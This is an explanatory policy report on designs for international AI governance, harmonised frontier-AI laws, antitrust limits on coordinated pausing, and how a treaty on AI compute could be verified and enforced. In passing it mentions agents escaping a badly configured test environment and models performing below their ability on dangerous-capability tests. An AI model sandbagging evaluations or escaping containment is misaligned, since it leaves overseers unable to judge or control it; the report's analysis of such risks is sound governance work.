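The table shows what each design would do if governments created it. The speed entries are rough judgments where the proposal or its historical model gives no date.

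| Design | Power | Members | Speed of creation | Needs both the US and China? | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting agency | Checks for violations and reports them | Most countries | Slow; the IAEA began work four years after Eisenhower's speech | Yes, to cover the leading companies | Regulates it |
| Certification | Certifies national regulators; members restrict trade with other countries | A few countries at first | Fast; target of six months after a summit to agree on a structure | Not at first | Regulates it, for civilian AI only |
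| Safety laboratory like CERN | None over companies | Countries that contribute | Moderate | No | Leaves it in place |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Has the sole right to build advanced AI | Open to all, with few inside the laboratory | Slow, though national bans could come first | Yes | Removes it |
| Consortium like Intelsat | Builds AGI jointly; has a monopoly in the later version | The US and some allies | About two years, if Intelsat is a guide | No | Could end it among members, but not with China |
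| Chips for Peace | Regulates at home and withholds chips from outsiders | The US and democratic allies | Fairly fast, since chip controls already exist | No | Regulates it among members |
| Prohibition treaty | Bans large training runs and dangerous research | A coalition led by the US and China | Slow | Yes | Removes it |

Only the Multinational AGI Consortium and the prohibition treaty would end the race, and both need the United States and China to take part. Most of the designs that could start quickly leave out China or have little power over the leading companies. If superintelligence is only a few years away, there may not be time to set up either of the two that would end the race.

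Governments could combine designs. Trager and colleagues think a scientific panel or a shared laboratory could help a certification body set its standards. Certification could also help enforce a ban. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two limits on computing power, with close supervision above the lower one and a ban above the higher one. If certification standards included both limits, a country would have to stop its companies from training anything above the higher limit or lose access to the other members' markets. The United States and China would still have to agree on that limit, but they would already have regulators and licensing systems that could apply it.

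## What would developers gain from harmonised rules?

Several of the largest frontier developers have asked governments for rules that would bind them, and most want those rules harmonised, meaning that the legal requirements would be the same or equivalent in several jurisdictions. Harmonisation could save a developer money, get its products to customers sooner, let it know in advance what the law requires, and stop careless rivals from undercutting it.

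Developers would save money by not repeating the same work for each country. If five countries each want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they could agree on one test, or keep their own tests and accept each other's results, which is called mutual recognition. Either way, the developer runs one test and, if the model passes, can sell it in all five countries.

Legal certainty matters to developers because they can plan around a strict rule more easily than around one that hasn't been written yet. American developers learned this in the summer of 2026, when the Trump administration was restricting and releasing frontier models with few published rules (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. In *The US is advancing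 AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), complained that the government was testing models before it had finished deciding how to test them.

A common rule can also set a minimum standard. Anthropic argued that without SB 53, California's law on frontier models, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, according to CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation*. OpenAI's leaders made a similar point on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*. In September they had paused training and evaluation of their most capable models, at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards.

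Companies would get the first three benefits, including less paperwork and clear answers, even if the common rule demanded almost nothing. A minimum standard helps careful companies only against the rivals it covers, and only if it is strict enough to change what those rivals do. So a developer can sincerely want harmonisation and still lobby for a weak version of it.

### What four laws require of one developer

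The table compares the main duties of a large frontier developer under the European Union's AI Act and three American state laws. The developer in this example earns more than $500 million a year and trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so all four laws apply to it.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Evaluate models and reduce systemic risks; keep records for the regulator | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Publish a safety framework | Publish a safety framework |
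| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report to the state |
| Outside audit | No general duty | No | No | Every year |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
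| In force | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The Illinois audit has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins. DLA Piper (2026) also quotes a clause in the Illinois law that forbids anyone it covers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. Like the other states, Illinois protects employees who report dangers, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that it requires confidential reporting channels.

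American law firms disagree about how far the state laws are already harmonised. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says that they already amount to a national standard in practice. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls them an "emerging patchwork". "Harmonized" fits the main documents better, since a company could write one safety framework and adapt it for all four regulators, but "patchwork" fits details such as who receives an incident report and how soon.

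Companies can reduce some of these differences without waiting for governments. If a developer's AI agent broke into another company's servers in 2027, the developer could write one report within New York's 72-hour deadline and send it to every regulator. That deadline would then apply in practice elsewhere, except where California required a report within a day. California's law also allows limited recognition, because the state can accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule in place of those required by its own.

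None of these laws requires a company to pass a government test before it releases a model. For now, harmonisation would mostly save developers legal work, filings and the cost of overlapping audits. The savings would be larger if several governments began to require their own tests. EU fines already matter far more than American ones. A developer with $30 billion in annual turnover could be fined $900 million in Europe, so making US state laws match would remove only part of its legal risk.

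### An invented example: five tests or one

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, wants to sell it in five markets, A to E, and each requires its own safety test. All the numbers here are invented. The tests take 4, 6, 8, 5 and 12 weeks and cost $1 million, $1.5 million, $2 million, $1 million and $4.5 million. Together they cost $10 million, and they take 35 weeks if the developer does them one after another.

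The five governments could instead accept a single test. The developer would pay for it once, plus $200,000 in paperwork for each market after the first. The table shows the effect of choosing C's test, which ranks in the middle for difficulty, or E's, which is the strictest. It also shows the effect on a smaller company that sells only in A.

| Company | Separate tests | C's test for everyone | E's test for everyone |
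|---|---|---|---|
| Sells in all five markets | 35 weeks, $10 million | 8 weeks, $2.8 million | 12 weeks, $5.3 million |
| Sells only in A | 4 weeks, $1 million | 8 weeks, $2 million | 12 weeks, $4.5 million |

The company that sells only in A loses under either common test. If the governments choose the strictest one, it pays $3.5 million more and waits eight weeks longer, with no second market where it can recover the cost. A company that sells in A, B and C would also pay more, $4.9 million instead of $4.5 million, but would finish six weeks sooner. It would save money only if it also entered D.

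Even the big developer may gain less time than the table suggests. If it had enough staff to take all five tests at once, it could finish them in 12 weeks. E's test would then save it $4.7 million but no time, and it would enter A eight weeks later than under A's own rule. Harmonisation saves the most time for companies that have to take the tests one by one.

The cost of a rule to a company also depends on what the company already does. If Heron's developer already ran E's test voluntarily, the strictest rule would add almost nothing to its costs, while a rival that had been skipping the test would have to start paying for it. A floor is meant to have this effect. But the same rule raises costs for a small company whose product was never dangerous, unless the law exempts the company.

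### Evidence from drugs, devices and trade

Drug companies can use a common application format even though each regulator still makes its own decisions. Regulators and companies from Europe, Japan and the United States set up the International Council for Harmonisation in 1990, and in 2000 they agreed on a standard structure for applications. A company can now assemble most of its evidence once. Kashoki and colleagues (2020) compared American and European decisions on new drugs between 2014 and 2016 and found that the two agencies agreed more than 90% of the time.

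Those results suggest that much of the second review confirms the first, but the rare disagreements can be very important. In the early 1960s, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide, which was already on sale in West Germany and Britain. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. A rule that obliged the United States to accept European approvals would have put it in American pharmacies.

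Medical device makers can go further and replace several factory inspections with one. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one approved auditor checks a manufacturer's quality system for regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The regulators can still inspect a factory if they suspect a problem. Canada made the programme compulsory in 2019, even for manufacturers that sold in none of the other four countries. Like the company in market A, those manufacturers had to join a system built for exporters.

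*Regionalism in Standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2008) found that regional agreements on standards increased trade between the countries that joined, but not necessarily their trade with other countries. Harmonisation could reduce exports from countries outside the agreement, especially where members had raised their standards. Mutual recognition promoted trade more consistently, unless the agreement accepted test results only for goods made inside the group.

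The trade evidence is encouraging for an American developer, but a Brazilian or Indian developer has more reason to worry about a standard that the United States and its allies write without its involvement. Trade studies measure sales, so they can't show whether the goods became safer. They also mostly cover products that stay the same after passing a test. An AI developer may update a model every few weeks, so a pass could soon apply to a version that nobody uses any more.

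### What the 737 MAX shows about trust

When one country's aviation regulator certifies a new aircraft, others accept much of that work. Aviation depends heavily on this recognition, because an aircraft that had to repeat every test in every country might never enter service. Recognition saved Boeing much duplicated effort when it sold the 737 MAX abroad, but it also led other regulators to accept the American regulator's mistake in certifying the aircraft.

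The Boeing 737 MAX had software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a reading from one sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and pilots' manuals didn't mention the system. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. An international panel of regulators later found that the FAA hadn't known enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. European regulators had approved the aircraft in 2017, relying on much of the FAA's work.

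Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash and Europe followed a day later, both before the United States. When the FAA cleared a modified version to fly again in November 2020, Europe did its own review, which took another ten weeks. Boeing had lost some of the benefit of recognition when it most needed quick approval.

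So a regulator that accepts a foreign test also needs to know who ran it and whether they were free to report bad results. Regulators could recognise each other's results while repeating a sample of the tests, and keep the right to stop a product in an emergency. This would reduce developers' savings in the invented example, but it would still be far less expensive than five full tests.

### What the companies have asked for

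OpenAI spent years asking for a single federal framework that would override state rules. According to PYMNTS, it turned to the states as a quicker route to harmonisation after a Republican attempt to block state AI laws failed in 2025. Under this approach, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", states pass laws that mirror one another and Congress later turns them into a national standard. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) sets out such a framework, with CAISI, the government's AI standards centre, as its main institution.

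In July 2026 OpenAI urged states to keep to a few core elements, namely safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. It warned against "policy creep" and said states shouldn't have to manage national security risks. By 9 September it supported broader rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules, endorsed four more California bills and wrote that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place". He also wanted compatible international standards, including on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI said it had reconsidered some of the bills because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

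Many employees had gone further than their companies by then. In July, more than 1,200 people at frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter arguing that no single company or country could slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories are asking for preparation to coordinate later, not a slowdown now. OpenAI endorsed the letter. Leo Gao, a signatory at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

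Dario Amodei proposed a way to set the pace in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay he published on 12 September. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes its three steps:

1. Independent evaluators would work permanently inside each frontier company, with access much like an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside large banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits. For example, once a model could exploit software flaws reliably enough, its developer would have to meet set alignment requirements before going further.
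3. Democracies would then seek coordination with other governments, including China's.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguishes this step from the other two. Letting outsiders in costs Anthropic money and requires it to give up some secrecy, so it is a credible sign of what the company believes. The other two steps would also bind its competitors, which makes them harder to take at face value.

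A follow-up on 30 November gave more detail on the law Amodei wanted. Companies would assess risks when they start training a model or using it internally, and officials could block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and began testing a 14-day waiting period on itself, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports.

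The two companies now agree on audits and mandatory rules but have described different kinds of harmonisation. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, with companies still liable for negligence even if they comply. OpenAI has put more emphasis on getting states to adopt similar rules. Letting states exceed a federal minimum would give developers less uniformity, but it would better protect the public if Congress set the minimum too low.

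### Why the companies can't simply agree

Competition law is a serious obstacle to a private agreement on the pace of AI development. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

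The legal risk depends on how the companies coordinate. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that developers stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that others pause work on similar models. The paper describes four versions. In the loosest, each company decides for itself under public pressure, which raises few legal problems but may achieve little. If the companies formally agree to pause, the legal risk is high. A shared auditor that contracts with each company separately would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still restrict another's products. In the fourth version, the law requires the pause.

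Felstead identifies a conflict between making an agreement effective and making it legal. Companies need clear promises, notices and penalties to trust one another, but a prosecutor could use those promises as proof of a conspiracy. Good motives might not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. A court might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

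Companies have legally safer options than agreeing to slow down together. Holland & Knight suggest that a court would view an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently. Embedded evaluators don't require any agreement between competitors. Amodei has asked for government mediation or antitrust waivers for measures that do, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations of his proposal within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

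A binding law would largely solve the problem, because a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with its competitors. The most valuable thing regulation can offer a careful developer may be a limit on its rivals that it can't lawfully negotiate with them. A statute is also better for the public than a waiver, because legislators, who could answer to voters, would choose the limit instead of the companies.

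### Would big companies write the rules for themselves?

Critics see the companies' requests as an attempt to form a cartel. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic wants to raise its rivals' costs, since a burden it has already accepted becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone. The economist Bruce Yandle used the term "Bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between those who support a regulation for profit and those who support it on principle, after the two groups that supported bans on selling alcohol. Il Foglio thinks Anthropic plays both roles.

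President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* cites in reply the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. This is called regulatory capture, and it is a danger here because the companies know more about their models than officials do and have supplied much of the detail in the proposals.

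The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that the outside evaluators may not be independent, reporting that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. A company that pays its own examiner has a conflict of interest, and the FAA's reliance on Boeing employees shows how badly such an arrangement can go. Regulators could instead choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers.

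But a profit motive doesn't make a rule bad. It helps to look at whom each rule burdens. An annual audit only for companies with more than $500 million in revenue burdens Anthropic and OpenAI but not a start-up. Letting a few market leaders agree on how fast everyone may improve is much closer to allowing an ordinary cartel. Il Foglio also asks whether anyone needs a global agreement on pace to stop agents from escaping a badly configured test environment. Better containment, quick incident reports and full liability would be cheaper remedies, though they might do less about AI that speeds up its own development.

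New companies face a greater risk from future rules than from current state laws. Revenue thresholds protect small developers, but capability thresholds might not, since an inexpensive open-weight model could eventually match what only large companies' models can do today. The American Conservative warns that heavy rules would strangle small competitors. Exempting them all would leave a gap in the minimum standards, because small companies can also build dangerous models. Governments could reduce the burden by paying for the first test or letting small companies use a public testing centre.

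### When the common rule is too weak, or comes too early

Participants tend to agree most easily on whatever the most reluctant of them will accept. OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's code of practice for AI models, according to PYMNTS. In September 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, it asked Congress for testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, close to a system that Brussels had just agreed to scale back. If Europe and the United States had harmonised their rules that month, the result could have been weaker than what either side had wanted at some point in the previous year.

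Differences between jurisdictions can also be useful. Illinois took most of its law from California and New York, then added yearly audits. Two years of results could show whether the audits find anything that companies had missed. A uniform rule that copied California in 2025 might have prevented that experiment.

Early agreement on measurements is risky too. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to decide when a developer needs stronger safeguards. Perplexity is fairly easy to calculate, but two models with similar scores might behave very differently once they can use tools and run for days. If treaties and contracts came to depend on it, companies would have a reason to optimise their models for it, and governments would be slow to replace it. Amodei complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions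 are slow, comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

Lawmakers can guard against this by letting an expert agency change the thresholds, or by making the rule expire, though developers would then lose some of the certainty they wanted. It would still be easier to harmonise procedures first, such as the format of incident reports, and leave disputed safety thresholds until researchers understand them better.

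### Harmonisation or pre-emption?

Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, can produce uniformity either by replacing state duties with national ones or by removing them without replacement. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports Amodei's objection that, without a federal plan, the ban would give the country "the worst of both worlds". The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the proposed ban.

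A bipartisan draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, offers more in exchange. It would block state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, but leave states free to regulate how people use them. Large developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, and CAISI would get $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In those respects the draft is tougher than any of the three state laws.

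According to its sponsors, it would also override state laws, including a California requirement to publish summaries of training data. They say the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but critics quoted in Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) said it was unclear how that differed from eliminating them. Thirty-six state attorneys general have signed a joint statement against broad pre-emption, according to Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit*.

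Supporters of a temporary freeze say it would give the country time to learn. *Be It Enacted*, published by Hyperdimensional in October 2025, had proposed a similar bargain: three years of limits on state laws in return for federal transparency duties. Courts would still hear claims for harm under existing law. That is a reasonable trade if Congress returns to the subject. But if an incident exposed a gap in the federal rules during those years, the states couldn't close it, and Congress has struggled to pass any AI safety law.

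The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills and put its safety rules in the FRONTIER Act. In September, Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the sponsors, said he hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections and took full control of six more state governments. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may now move faster than Congress. Developers who want uniform rules soon will therefore have to persuade many state legislatures to copy one another, and each can add its own requirement, as Illinois did.

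## Could an international agreement be checked and enforced?

Governments could probably learn to check compliance with an agreement on large AI data centres within a few years, if they paid for the equipment and let inspectors in. Small secret projects would be much harder to detect. Nobody has a safe way to force the United States or China to comply.

Agreements without checks are easier to reach. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions made by AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how this would work. A promise like that may reduce tension, but it gives a government that fears a rival's secret project little reason to stop its own.

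### What would inspectors have to find out?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reduce the checks on large-scale computing to four questions:

- Did the developer train and run the model in the way it declared?
- Does the model meet the rules, for example by passing a required safety test?
- Does the declared work account for everything a known data centre did?
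- Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or many chips scattered across small sites?

A country that wanted to cheat would look for the violation that inspectors were least able to detect, so an agreement is only as reliable as its weakest check.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that governments can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. This conclusion rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers could spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Governments can already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared goal. Detailed rules on AI in weapons would remain very hard to verify, because armed forces would have to show rivals how their weapons work.

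### The draft agreement and its thresholds

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, shows how much a strict ban would have to cover. It sets limits on the number of computing operations in a training run:

- **Above 10²⁴:** banned.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** allowed with approval and monitoring.
- **Below 10²²:** allowed without oversight.
- **Further training of models that already exist:** banned above 10²³.

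These limits are low. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, would be 100 times over the limit.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared and monitored building. The table shows why Scher and colleagues chose 16. Its times are for chips that run efficiently and use a fast, low-precision number format.

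| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | When authorities should have found the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The draft is inconsistent about the smallest clusters. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to declare every cluster above the limit, while an appendix timetable allows two years to find them all. The longer period is more realistic, since Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.

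### Why do the thresholds weaken over time?

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as methods improve, the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model falls to a third each year. If a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁴ operations to train today, it would take about 3.7 × 10²² after three years. After a little over four years it would take fewer than 10²², so a developer could train it without telling anyone.

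Sixteen unmonitored H100s would need two years to train that model today. After three years of such progress, they would need only 27 days. To keep the two-year delay, the agreement would by then have to monitor anyone who owned a single H100. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation about sevenfold on its own.

This is why the draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and notice when they change jobs. Inspectors would also check that monitored training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest secret research.

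A few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers could still escape notice. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), another paper from the institute, takes no position on which research an agreement should prohibit. Many useful improvements to AI would fall near the line between permitted and prohibited research, wherever governments drew it.

### How could inspectors check?

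| Method | Readiness | Likely evasion | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and location checks | Registers could start now; secure tracking inside chips would take years | Smuggling, false sales records, refusing software updates | How many chips a country has, and where |
| Satellites and power records | Ready for sites with 10,000 or more chips | Smaller sites, data centres disguised as factories | Location and rough size of data centres |
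| On-site inspection | Ready, but needs many inspectors | Moving chips or hiding records before a visit | Possibly code, data and the layout of the site |
| Records of computation | Some parts exist; most need development and testing | False records, altered equipment, undeclared chips | In principle, only whether the developer obeyed the rules |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready | Small, loyal teams and threats against staff | Whatever the person knows |

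**Chips.** New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies make the most advanced ones. Existing chips are harder to track. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Software updates could make chips report their location, but owners could decline to install them.

The United States already has some experience with such checks through its export controls. In November 2026 the Trump administration required overseas data centres that serve companies in China to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). American officials had been investigating the Singapore-based company Megaspeed since 2024 on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Inspectors would struggle to trace a government's chips if it takes more than two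 years to trace those of one company.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using export controls to test methods for a later treaty. Some methods, such as comparing a customer's declared use of its chips with its line of business, would be cheap and reveal little. Export controls can't test whether the United States would accept the same checks on itself.

**Satellites and power.** An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home. A site with 10,000 of them needs at least 7 megawatts and usually has visible electrical equipment and a distinctive heat pattern. A site with 1,000 needs a tenth of that and is much easier to miss. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting aluminium smelters, because they use enough electricity to disguise a large data centre. Satellites reveal little about the models, but a list of data centres would help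 a country choose targets. The Soviet Union had the same fear when the Americans proposed atomic inspections.

**Inspections.** *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that inspectors could visit data centres now, without new technology, but notes that visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Under the institute's draft, inspectors could demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the United States and China, the first two members of the governing council, would both have to approve each of these inspections, so either could block a visit to its own secret project.

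American and Chinese inspectors would also have to approve every training run between the two thresholds, after seeing all the code and data. Few companies would willingly show that much to a foreign rival. According to The Indian Express's *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, Chinese regulators can already examine the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but no outside evaluator has a continuing role inside Chinese laboratories. Domestic evaluators would be a more acceptable first step, though the other country would have less reason to trust them.

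**Records of computation.** Harack and colleagues describe a way to check a model without giving it to a rival. If Heron's developer had to show that the model had passed a biological weapons test, the check could work roughly like this:

1. Equipment in the developer's data centre turns the training data, program and finished model into short codes called cryptographic commitments. The codes don't reveal the contents, but the developer can't change the contents later without also changing the codes.
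2. The developer sends the encrypted files to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and inspected.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the codes, then run the other country's secret tests.
4. Only the results leave the building.

Some advanced chips already have security features that could produce the codes, or inspectors could attach new devices to the network. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only months to design and install, but acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of using them widely are unknown. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a related method, which records the traffic between a group of chips and the outside world. This method provides evidence of what known chips did but can't find undeclared ones.

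Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around these technical checks until researchers have developed and attacked them much more thoroughly. The neutral data centre would also be a very attractive target for spies, since it would handle both countries' secrets. Test results can be misleading even without tampering, because some models may perform below their ability on dangerous tasks.

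**Whistleblowers.** A secret project with thousands of chips would need researchers, technicians and suppliers, and any of them might report it. The draft would offer them asylum, protect their families and void contracts that forbid them to speak. But many engineers would see reporting to a rival government as treason, and the project could rely on a small team chosen for its loyalty. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but say it is unclear how well they would work.

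No single verification method is good enough, but a large project would have to evade several at once. Whether that is sufficient depends on the agreement. Common safety standards would still be useful if inspectors missed a few violations, but a ban on superintelligence could fail completely if they missed one successful project.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper with Chinese and Western contributors, argues that better verification could help the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks. Waiting for perfect methods would leave the race unchecked. In *AI race needs a brake pedal*, an opinion article in The Korea Times, Nicolas Miailhe proposes slowing down first to gain time to build the checks. But until the checks were ready, both countries would have to trust each other.

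### What would happen to a country that cheated?

Sanctions may be too slow, because trade penalties rarely change a government's policy in weeks. A country with 100,000 H100s in a monitored data centre could expel the inspectors and perform Heron's 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, though it would need time to prepare and wouldn't necessarily get a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying existing chips and chip factories would give other countries far more time to respond, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

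The draft starts with diplomacy and trade sanctions. Losing market access might persuade a small exporter to comply, but sanctions would also hurt the countries that imposed them, especially if the cheater were the United States or China. North Korea continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

Members could also cut off the cheater's chip supply. This would work best against a country with no chip industry, though its existing chips would keep running for years. A cutoff could also push the country to build chip factories that inspectors couldn't visit, as American controls have already encouraged China to make its own chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that strong export controls and security might preserve the American lead and make an agreement unnecessary. That is a risky assumption because chips are being smuggled and the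 American lead is short.

Scher and colleagues mention **remote shutdown** as an option for countries worried that others would withdraw from an agreement. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres, or build chips that stopped working unless several countries renewed the chips' licences. Remote shutdown would take effect much faster than sanctions. But a hacker or a hostile government could use the switches to disable hospitals and banks that relied on AI. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

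As a last resort, the draft allows force, including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and air strikes on data centres. Any member could use force if it had credible evidence and considered the attack necessary and proportionate. The governing council would review the attack, but in an emergency it could do so afterwards. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

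The precedents for using force involve much weaker countries, such as Iran in 2025. The draft asks members not to retaliate against justified attacks, but a government is unlikely to accept its attacker's judgment that an attack was justified. A threat of force might still discourage cheating, but against the United States or China it would carry the same risk of nuclear war as the sabotage threats that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose.

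### Could the body itself become too powerful?

An organisation powerful enough to stop an AI race could misuse that power. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralise information and power, expose secrets and hinder innovation. Under the institute's draft, governments would track researchers, approve training runs and punish some kinds of research. An authoritarian government could use these powers to monitor scientists it distrusted, and a democratic government could be tempted to do the same.

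Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because they expect that without an agreement a private company would probably build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. This is a strong answer if superintelligence is close and someone could control it. If it is decades away, the surveillance would begin long before the agreement prevented any dictatorship.

Another danger is that the American and Chinese governments could take over the body and use the agreement to protect a two-country monopoly. They would receive everything it learned, including information about companies in other countries that competed with American and Chinese ones. Adding members to the governing council would make a takeover harder but would also slow the council's decisions.

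Competing developers lower prices, try different safety methods and have a reason to expose each other's mistakes. Giving one laboratory the sole right to build advanced AI would remove most of these benefits. A common minimum standard would preserve many more of them, and even the institute's draft would let companies compete to sell existing models and specialised tools, such as software for medical diagnosis.

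Designers can reduce these dangers in several ways, but each has a drawback. **Shared control**, with a veto for each country, would stop one country from using the body against another, but a country that cheated could also veto action against itself.

**Separating inspection from development** is easier to defend. An AI inspectorate could follow the example of the IAEA, which neither builds weapons nor punishes violations itself. Anyone who took over the inspectorate would gain a lot of information, but not the control of the world's most powerful AI that they would get by taking over a single international laboratory. The drawback is slower enforcement, since inspectors would have to wait for governments to act.

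A **limited mandate** would also help. A treaty could expire unless members renewed it. It could also leave universities, hobbyists and most businesses alone, as Baker and colleagues do by considering only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. But as training gets cheaper, the body would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues consider such monitoring morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, which is one reason they would restrict research instead.

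## Which international bodies exist, and what will governments accept?

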